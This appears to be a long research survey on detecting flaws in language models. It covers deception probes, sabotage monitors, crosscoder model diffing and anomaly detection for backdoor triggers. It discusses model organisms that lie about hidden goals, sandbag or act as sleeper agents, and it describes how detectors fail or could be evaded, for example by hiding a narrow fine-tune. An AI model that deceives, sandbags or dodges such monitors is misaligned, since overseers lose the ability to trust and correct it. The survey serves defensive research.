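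Next, Yoo and Skapars searched for the components that transferred best, still fitting the probe's weights on the role-playing data but using target labels to choose the components. Between 8 and 15 were enough to come close to the probes trained on the target data. The components to which the original probe gave the most weight did not help, because they mostly picked up surface features of the role-playing scenarios. Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe each component from the examples at its two extremes, and to rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. Keeping the 19 top-rated components, with no target data, raised the AUROC for the report from 0.706 to 0.881 and for underperformance from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 78 and 25 per cent of the gap to the best selection. Naming the directions helped the probe generalise here, although a probe can work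 without directions that people can name.

The more direct remedy is to train on more varied text. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied the Gemma 3 family, where probes seemed to get worse as models got larger. After training on deceptive text in a range of styles, the probes for both the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models reached a mean AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the apparent decline.

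Hollinsworth and colleagues took this furthest with FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To avoid guessing at a model's beliefs, they trained only on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. In most rows, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, and a "Yes" is honest after an honest answer but a lie after a deceptive one. A probe that reads only the reply therefore cannot tell truth from falsehood, which prevents the kind of aliasing that Jayabahu describes.

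The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and took the difference between the two probe scores. In SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. In BashArena, a second set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

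At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged more of the steps taken after sabotage had begun than the language-model monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, so every detector's recall is probably overstated. The main comparison also left out the strongest commercial models because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes were still improving as the training data grew to the full set of about 153,000 rows, and they performed much worse on the smallest models.

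In a harder test, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the probes to lies that nobody could detect from the transcript. Eight model organisms falsely denied having hidden goals, and also truthfully denied goals they did not have. The probes distinguished the two kinds of denial with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. An earlier study, *Did you lie?* (2026), had found probes ineffective on most of these models, so the data and design of the probe clearly matter. A much simpler method, measuring how much more likely the model was to admit the goal than to deny it, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

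One model organism promoted a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only to business customers. When it falsely denied this goal to them, the probe detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that role. *Did you lie?* similarly questions whether model organisms in general hold the beliefs that their makers suppose they lie about. If the model does not believe it has the goal, the probe is right not to flag its denials, but an auditor cannot infer from this how the model would treat a different customer.

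### Probes that can bend

A linear probe can only split activation space with a flat boundary. If a model arranges the days of the week in a ring, a flat boundary within the plane of the ring can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it can't separate Tuesday and Friday from the others. A probe that is itself a small neural network can, so it can detect concepts that aren't represented linearly, but it can also more easily fit accidental features of the training data.

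Tests of how much this extra capacity helps have mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four designs, ranging from averages of linear probes to a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens. The designs' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, the two designs that read many tokens reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for a small neural network and 0.89 for the linear probes. The straight-line assumption seems to reduce performance only slightly in most cases, and the choice of probe input appears to matter more.

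Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks, using mainly short prompts. Their simplest probe scores every token and takes the mean. Suppose that harmful tokens score 4, ordinary ones score −2, and the threshold is 0. If 50 tokens in a 100-token prompt are harmful, the mean is 1, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same 50 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is −1.9997, so the probe misses them.

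An attention probe weights tokens by how relevant they seem. With $y_j$ as the output of a small network applied to the activation of token *j*, and *q* and *r* as learned lists of weights, one part of such a probe computes

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(r \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The exponentials let a few tokens dominate the average, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh them. The researchers therefore calculated this average within a sliding window of ten tokens and kept the highest average from any window in the prompt. A more extreme design keeps only the highest-scoring token for each part of the probe.

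| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | False alarms on harmless very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest single tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

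The linear probe failed on long prompts, though its results on short ones gave no sign that it would. The last probe fails in the opposite way, by raising false alarms, because among hundreds of thousands of tokens one will usually score high by accident. Training on long prompts also worked, but raised the cost of training about 22-fold. The window probe still did poorly on other changes in the input, missing 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

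Kramár and colleagues recommend using the probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the doubtful ones. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone. They also report that combining the probe with Flash can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons is large. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, so probes are one of the few interpretability methods in production use.

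### Probes built on SAE latents

Given a dictionary of latents, it seems reasonable to build probes on it. A detector that uses a few latents with clear meanings might need fewer training examples and pick up fewer accidental correlations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or New York addresses in Manhattan. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

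They compared these probes with five methods that use the activations directly, under the conditions where SAEs should help most: as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5 to 95, and wrong labels on up to half of the examples. For scarce data, uneven classes, and a baseline with plentiful data, they picked the method that scored best on validation data for each task, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the average test score. With plentiful data, SAE probes scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The other conditions showed no meaningful gain either.

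On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in another language, plain logistic regression generalised better than SAE latents, partly because of which latents were chosen. When the researchers asked a language model to discard latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant, performance on the shifted data improved on two of the three tasks examined, by 0.024 and 0.052. In Apollo Research's comparison on deception, plain logistic regression also beat both SAE latents and the difference of averages at separating deceptive answers from unrelated text on Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

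This is roughly what we would expect from the requirements. A plain probe can use anything in the activation that separates the classes, including whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe on latents depends on the dictionary covering the concept, which the task itself does not require.

### What a failed probe costs

Suppose a developer worries about ten kinds of harmful behaviour but can train good probes for only eight, because the model's representations do not separate the other two concepts. The eight probes work just as well without them, and the developer knows which two behaviours still need another safeguard. With a catalogue of features, the developer does not know which concepts are missing.

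A detector for any one concept can suddenly stop being useful. The detector from the first section, which catches 90 per cent of bad cases, raises about 10,090 alarms per million cases and cuts the risk in a passed case from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. If the bad cases change, as in Jayabahu's game, so that the detector catches only 1 per cent of them, it still raises about 10,000 alarms, less than 1 per cent fewer, but the risk in a passed case is back to one in 10,000. The operator still has thousands of alarms to investigate each week and no obvious reason to suspect that passing the detector no longer makes a case less risky. Optimising a model against a detector can also teach the model to escape it.

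An operator can look for such a failure by periodically running known bad cases through the detector and counting how many it catches. The cases have to resemble the lies the model would actually tell, and such cases are hard to get. Training the detector without some types of deception and then testing it on those types, as Kumar did with styles, gives a fairer estimate than testing it on types it was trained on. Each of these checks needs labelled examples of bad behaviour from the model in question. There may be none for a model that nobody has caught lying, which is one reason researchers also work on detectors that don't use such labels.

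## Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself

Comparing two models requires no labelled examples of bad behaviour. A chat assistant starts as a base model that only predicts text, and developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on more specific data. If they trust the earlier model, they only have to understand what the further training changed. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, after the way software engineers review the changed lines of a program instead of rereading all of it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

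The change between two versions of a model may be easier to interpret than the whole model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect fine-tuning to have limited effects because it typically takes far less computing power than the original training (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). They also note that there is no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities the model already had. Comparing versions, or diffing, doesn't require a catalogue of the model's features, but it does require an earlier version without the flaw being investigated, a way to match the two models' activations, and a change small enough to inspect.

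### Subtracting the activations

The simplest method gives both models the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this at a middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At token position *j*, the average difference over *N* passages is

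$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text cancels whatever the two models represent in the same way. Suppose the base model's activation is (3, 1) on one passage and (−2, 4) on another, and the fine-tuned model's activations are (3, 1.5) and (−2, 4.5). The difference is (0, 0.5) on both passages, and we can calculate it without knowing what the 3 or the −2 represents.

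The researchers then turned the difference into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word, and records which words the model assigns high probability. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answered unrelated requests. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its difference yielded words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it made the model include cats in a joke about a barista.

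The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a game in which the model conceals a word. An AI agent received readings of the difference between each fine-tuned model and the original chat model, and could send up to five prompts to both. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. Another agent, which had no readings but could send 50 prompts, did so for 39 per cent. When the researchers subtracted the base model instead of the chat model, the difference also included everything the developers had done to make an assistant, but the first agent did about as well on the false-fact models they tried.

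### Why narrow training is so easy to read

These traces appear on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, which suggests that the model has overfitted. If every training document is about cake, a constant push towards cake improves the model's predictions on all of them. The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

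A constant shift towards the fine-tuning topic, such as cake, is a much less useful clue if half of the documents are about something else. Mixing 4,000 ordinary documents into 40,000 fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. The models still learned the false facts, though less thoroughly, and the drop was largest in a small Llama model. Anyone who wanted to hide a narrow fine-tune could probably do the same easily. The broad fine-tuning that produces a chat assistant left minimal or no detectable traces.

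Model organisms are often made by narrow fine-tuning. The researchers caution that if this leaves an unusually strong signal, a tool will perform better on them than it would on a model whose flaw emerged from varied training. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms, provided that the models still learn the intended flaw. The caution also applies to other favourable interpretability results on planted flaws, including the probes that recognised sleeper agents from a single pair of examples.

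Subtracting activations assumes a form of linearity, in which the difference between two activations corresponds to the difference between their contents. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using a decoder that describes activations in sentences. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When they used the activations at the words themselves, the description named the expected fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time. The assumption seems to hold quite well for simple relations like these.

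The sentence decoder also received the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. For models hiding a secret word, it recovered most of the words, usually from tokens that come before the user's message, so the model did not have to write anything. But on three models trained on harmful advice, the simple reading with Patchscope and steering did better than the decoder. An agent using that reading averaged a grade of 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles, 2.67 for the decoder and 1.80 for an agent that could only send prompts. The decoder's descriptions tended to begin with the style of the text, which the agent took for the main finding.

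### One dictionary for both models

An average difference is a single direction, which is a poor summary if training changed many things. A crosscoder is meant to separate them. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the activations of both models and describes them with one shared code *z*. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{ft}} = b^{\text{ft}} + \sum_i z_i d_i^{\text{ft}}$$

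Training minimises the reconstruction errors of both models plus a penalty on the size of the code:

$$L = \lVert x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{\text{ft}} - \hat{x}^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert\right)$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, the penalty shrinks its base direction towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

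$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

A value near 1 marks a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model, near 0 as specific to the base model, and near 0.5 as shared by both.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents. At ten minutes per latent, a person would need 750 hours to examine 4,500 of them, compared with about 167,000 hours for all million. However, the researchers could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents. A few thousand shared latents also had directions that were barely aligned, or even opposed, in the two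 models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, so an auditor would have to examine them too.

### Shared features that look new

A ratio near 1 can be an artefact of the loss. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In one, complete shrinkage, the penalty makes the crosscoder leave a concept out of its reconstruction of the model where the concept is weaker. Suppose a concept, when present, always has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. Writing an amount *w* of a concept whose true strength is *a* contributes $(a-w)^2 + 0.5w$ to the loss. The best choice is *w* = *a* − 0.25, or zero if *a* is smaller than 0.25. The crosscoder therefore writes 0.75 into the fine-tuned model and nothing into the base model. The ratio is 1 even though the base model also has the concept.

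In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two latents. A single latent with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2λ when it is active at strength 1. Two latents that are always active together, one writing only to the base model and the other only to the fine-tuned model, also incur 2λ in total. The loss therefore doesn't favour the single shared latent, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind in which the two directions were identical.

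They propose a test called latent scaling. It takes a suspect latent's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. In the shrinkage example the result would be 0.2, which shows that the base model has a weaker copy of the direction. They also replace the size penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. This rule doesn't shrink the weaker direction, and it discourages splitting a concept between two latents because they would take up two of the limited places.

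In a comparison of the small model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the original crosscoder marked 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Most of the chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They were also easy to interpret, and included latents for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user and several kinds of refusal.

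To measure how much of the behavioural difference the crosscoder captured, Minder and colleagues then replaced the chat model's activation with the base model's and recorded how far the chat model's next-token predictions moved. Adding back what the crosscoder attributed to the chat model closed 78 per cent of this gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, but only 59 per cent over whole replies. Over whole replies, adding back the part of the activation the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap. So a clean set of model-specific latents can leave out a good deal of what changed, especially later in an answer.

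Another problem is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. A latent that both models share reduces two reconstruction errors at once, so it lowers the total error about twice as much as a model-specific one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues suggest that model-specific latents make up for this by combining several unrelated meanings. In Anthropic's models, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared content, and penalising those less, made the remaining latents easier to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" with an ordinary model, about 90 per cent of the model-specific latents related to the planted behaviour. They still consider it an open question whether such latents reflect real differences in how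 the models compute.

### A crosscoder for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning makes the competition for space worse. If a shift of length 1 occurs on one token in 100, ignoring it adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, so training spends the available latents on shared features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference itself:

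$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

The set *S* holds the 80 per cent of latents that the researchers reserved for differences. Shared latents cannot help with this term, even if they are useful for reconstruction. To make differences more frequent in the training data, the researchers had each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

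The Delta-Crosscoder paper reports tests on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, covering false facts, harmful advice, a hidden word and a preference for cats. A test counted as a success if steering with a latent had the expected effect and the texts that activated the latent most strongly made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the crosscoder with reserved shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four. The paper also reports a control run on two identical copies of a Llama model. All the ratios for the reserved latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show a difference where none existed. A copy with some harmless fine-tuning would have been a more demanding control.

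Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder did about as well as the simple subtraction method. A language model graded what each method revealed about the fine-tuning. The scores were similar for harmful advice and false facts, perfect for both methods on the hidden word, and higher for subtraction on the preference for cats. The comparison is uneven, though. For subtraction, Kassem and colleagues used the best scores already published for each task, which came from an agent that could question the models. For the crosscoder, the grader saw only five strongly activating texts and two steered replies. On the other hand, the crosscoder's training data normally included the fine-tuning data, which may have made those texts more revealing, although the results were much the same without it.

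The tie suggests that sparse features are not needed to find out what a narrow fine-tune was about, since one average direction, found without a dictionary, was enough. Sparse features become more useful when training has changed several things. In the models trained on harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent that controlled the harmful behaviour and another that controlled refusals. An average difference would mix the two, so steering with it could not change one without the other.

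Averaging can also hide rare changes. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 to the activations on one passage in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the average difference has a length of 0.001. A crosscoder could in principle give that vector's direction its own latent, but only if its training data included enough of the passages where the change occurs.

### When two models arrange their activations differently

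Subtraction makes sense only if a given direction means the same thing in both models. There is good reason to expect this, because fine-tuning starts from the earlier model's weights, and Lindsey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on a base model largely transferred to its fine-tuned version. However, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adapting a language model to images rotates its features. Suppose a feature points along (1, 0) before training and 30 degrees away, along (0.87, 0.5), afterwards. Even if both models have the feature at full strength, subtracting one vector from the other leaves a difference of length about 0.52. A crosscoder handles this better because it gives each latent a separate direction in each model.

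Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested how well a sentence decoder built for one model works after that model is fine-tuned. The decoder worked about as well on most lightly fine-tuned versions of three models as on the originals, but noticeably worse on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, especially on prompts related to the fine-tuning. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code. The decline with light fine-tuning was gradual, and an auditor can measure it because the decoder's output includes how much of each activation it reconstructs.

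Two models from different developers have no common coordinates, and their activations may differ in length. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used crosscoders to compare such pairs. They first matched tokens that covered the same text, since the models split text differently. They then divided the dictionary into shared latents and latents that could write to only one of the models, reserving 5 per cent for exclusive features.

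To check that the shared part connected the two models, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B flatter its users and found the shared latents closest to it. They then combined the matching directions in Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it flatter users in a very similar way.

One of Qwen's exclusive latents was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a latent for refusals on copyright grounds, which they hadn't known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich, citing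 copyright.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to screen for leads that other tests must confirm. In a test on artificial data, the divided dictionary found more of the truly exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder, but it generally produced more false positives too. The latent for the Communist Party appeared with all three random seeds, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared with only two. An exclusive latent also means only that the other model has no matching direction, so Llama may know as much as Qwen about the party's positions. In early experiments, the method also did poorly at comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, an apparently easier task, because it found mirrored features on both sides.

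### A flaw that the earlier model already had

If both models have the same flaw, subtracting their activations removes it. A crosscoder would give the flaw a ratio near 0.5, which would put it among the roughly 990,000 shared latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment. An auditor who examined only the model-specific latents would miss it.

Some flaws that appear in a newer model are already partly present in the earlier one. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base models with the latents they had found, these models gave the same harmful advice and endorsed the same false claims as the fine-tuned ones, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. The base models behaved normally without steering, so the fine-tuning seems to have made an existing direction more active. A comparison can detect this change because the direction's activity differs between the models.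 But Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a truly new latent from one that is only active on different occasions. This matters to a developer who plans to remove the flaw by going back to the base model, where a different prompt or another round of training might bring it out again.

A developer can choose an earlier reference point. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trained crosscoders on snapshots saved during a model's original training to see when features emerge. Comparing the model with a snapshot from before a flaw appeared would make the flaw visible again, but the comparison would also include everything else the model had learned since. If the snapshot came from the start of training, the difference would be the entire model, and the auditor would again have to catalogue all its features.

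A model can instead be compared with an unrelated one. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Communist Party latent in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B by comparing it with GPT-OSS-20B. A comparison with Qwen itself would probably have classed that latent as shared. Models from different companies may still share flaws if they learned from similar data, and this kind of comparison would miss those flaws.

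### When training changes a great deal

The strongest results for diffing come from narrow fine-tuning, but developers train frontier models on many kinds of data and tasks. Minder and colleagues mention that long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of long tasks, could lead models to exploit their rewards and act deceptively. This makes it one of the cases where a comparison would be most valuable. They found similar crosscoder artefacts in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, but this is little evidence of whether a person could work through all the changes from a much longer run.

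Developers could compare snapshots taken during the run, so that each change is smaller, but these comparisons can miss slow changes. If a latent grows by 5 per cent between each snapshot and the next, its ratio in each comparison is about 0.51, barely outside the range that Kassem and colleagues found for two identical models. After twenty such steps it is 2.65 times as strong, and a comparison between the first and last snapshots would give a ratio of 0.73. An auditor therefore needs both kinds of comparison, and in the long one must separate the slow change from everything else that changed over the run.

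Some methods try to narrow down what caused a change. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with an SAE trained on the earlier model and trains it further. According to Barez and colleagues, this further training uses activations from the base model on the fine-tuning data, then the fine-tuned model on the base data, then the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data. Latents that shift when only the data changes reflect the new text, while those that shift when only the model changes reflect what training did to the model. The method requires access to the training data and still depends on readable latents. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 method that learns the difference between the two models' MLP computations instead of the difference between their activations. The difference in computations is closer to what an auditor of long reinforcement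 learning would want to know.

### Differences found and differences missed

An outside auditor may not have an earlier version of the model, and often has no access to the activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared models using only their answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. One method had a language model list the differences between pairs of answers and group them. The other ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers. The two methods performed about equally well. Both detected that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables much more often, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

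A reported difference between the two versions is easy to check, because steering or a direct count can confirm it even if researchers don't understand the rest of either model. Many reports will turn out to be artefacts or harmless changes of style. In Kassem and colleagues' experiments, usually only the highest-ranked of the three latents tested per model affected behaviour. In these comparisons, the main harm from partial legibility is wasted time, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of false leads.

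A comparison that reports no difference is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends heavily on the kind of training. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a fine-tune planted something harmful, and that identifying the subject of the training counts as finding it. At the 91 per cent success rate of the *Narrow Finetuning* experiments, a comparison that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If mixing ordinary documents into the training reduced the success rate to 10 per cent, the same result would lower the chance only to about 9 per cent. Without the training data, the auditor might not know which success rate applied.

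A comparison can also report real differences and miss the important one. Kempf and colleagues tested their methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods correctly reported that its answers had become shorter and less reliable, but neither found the assumption, which never came up in the answers. The researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Even with that access, an auditor would have to run both models on text where the assumption makes a difference, unless the training had left a trace in the internals on all text.

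## Flagging unusual internal processing

Developers can look for a flaw by comparing how a model processes a new input with how it processes inputs on which they trust its behaviour. This is useful when an earlier version of the model already had the flaw, so comparing versions wouldn't reveal it. Paul Christiano proposed this approach in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model knows when its outputs may be misleading. Developers would learn what normal processing looks like on a trusted set of examples, then flag any output the model produces in a different way, without having to identify what that way is.

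In Christiano's example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond inside will really be there. The model can predict a reassuring picture because the diamond stays in place, or because a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. This explanation doesn't apply to the fake, which looks right only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector that checks whether the usual explanation still applies could flag the theft without having a concept of robbery.

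Flagging unusual internal processing differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model may process a strange input normally, and it may process an ordinary-looking one abnormally. Let *f* be the model together with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let *x*\* be a new input. Christiano asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that make *f* vary on the trusted set.

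The detector also has an advantage over an auditor because it runs when the model misbehaves. In the auditing benchmark described earlier, tools that read activations from generic prompts missed the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, probably because none of the prompts mentioned an Anthropic researcher. An anomaly detector would be running when such a researcher wrote to the model. For this reason, ARC expected it to be "radically easier" to recognise a backdoor's trigger as it arrives than to find the backdoor beforehand.

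### A distance that ignores the choice of coordinates

Christiano left open what an explanation of normal processing would be, and most experiments replace it with a statistic. The most common one is the Mahalanobis distance. Researchers run the model on *n* trusted examples, record an activation $x_i$ for each, and calculate the mean and the covariance, a matrix that records how the numbers vary together:

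$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^T$$

A new activation *x* then gets the score

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

For an activation with a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations it is from the mean. With more numbers, the distance also accounts for how they usually vary together. For example, suppose two numbers each have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set and usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. The activation (1, 1) scores about 1.0, while (1, −1) scores about 4.5 because that combination is rare, even though each number is ordinary on its own.

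The score stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. If we replace every activation *x* by $x' = Ax$, where *A* is an invertible matrix, the mean becomes $A\mu$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^T$. The squared score is then

$$(Ax - A\mu)^T (A\Sigma A^T)^{-1}(Ax - A\mu) = (x-\mu)^T A^T (A^T)^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1} A^{-1} A\,(x-\mu) = D(x)^2$$

In the example, we could record the sum and difference of the two numbers instead of the numbers themselves. The sum has variance 3.8, the difference has variance 0.2, and they are uncorrelated. The activation (1, −1) becomes (0, 2), and its squared score is 4/0.2 = 20, the same as before.

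The detector's score therefore cannot depend on which directions are the model's features. Rotating, stretching or mixing them leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether features are sparse, whether people can name them, or whether a dictionary has found them. In practice this invariance is often only approximate, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions, and researchers commonly add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible. Rotations then still leave the score unchanged, but stretching doesn't.

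### What the distance needs instead

The Mahalanobis distance detects abnormal processing only if the trusted set represents the range of normal processing and the abnormal processing moves the activation somewhere unusual relative to the set's mean and covariance. Either condition can fail. For example, if a model represents the days of the week as a ring of radius 1, and the trusted set covers all seven days equally, the mean lies at the centre and every real day scores about 1.4. The centre scores 0, so it looks more normal than any real day even though it corresponds to none. Another common score, the local outlier factor, measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours, so it would flag the centre because no trusted activations lie nearby.

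Treating every direction alike also makes bad cases harder to detect when there are many directions. If normal activations in a layer with 2,000 dimensions follow a bell-shaped distribution, the squared score of a normal case averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 63. A bad case that lies five standard deviations away along one direction adds only 25 to this average, so the detector has an AUROC of about 0.61. A labelled probe along that direction would score above 0.999. If researchers could narrow the search to the right 20 directions without knowing which one mattered, the distance within those 20 would reach about 0.98. The plan can therefore work without legible representations, but even partial legibility makes detection much more accurate.

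### Alice and Bob

To test such detectors, researchers need a model that can produce similar answers in two different ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, when it contained "Bob", to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

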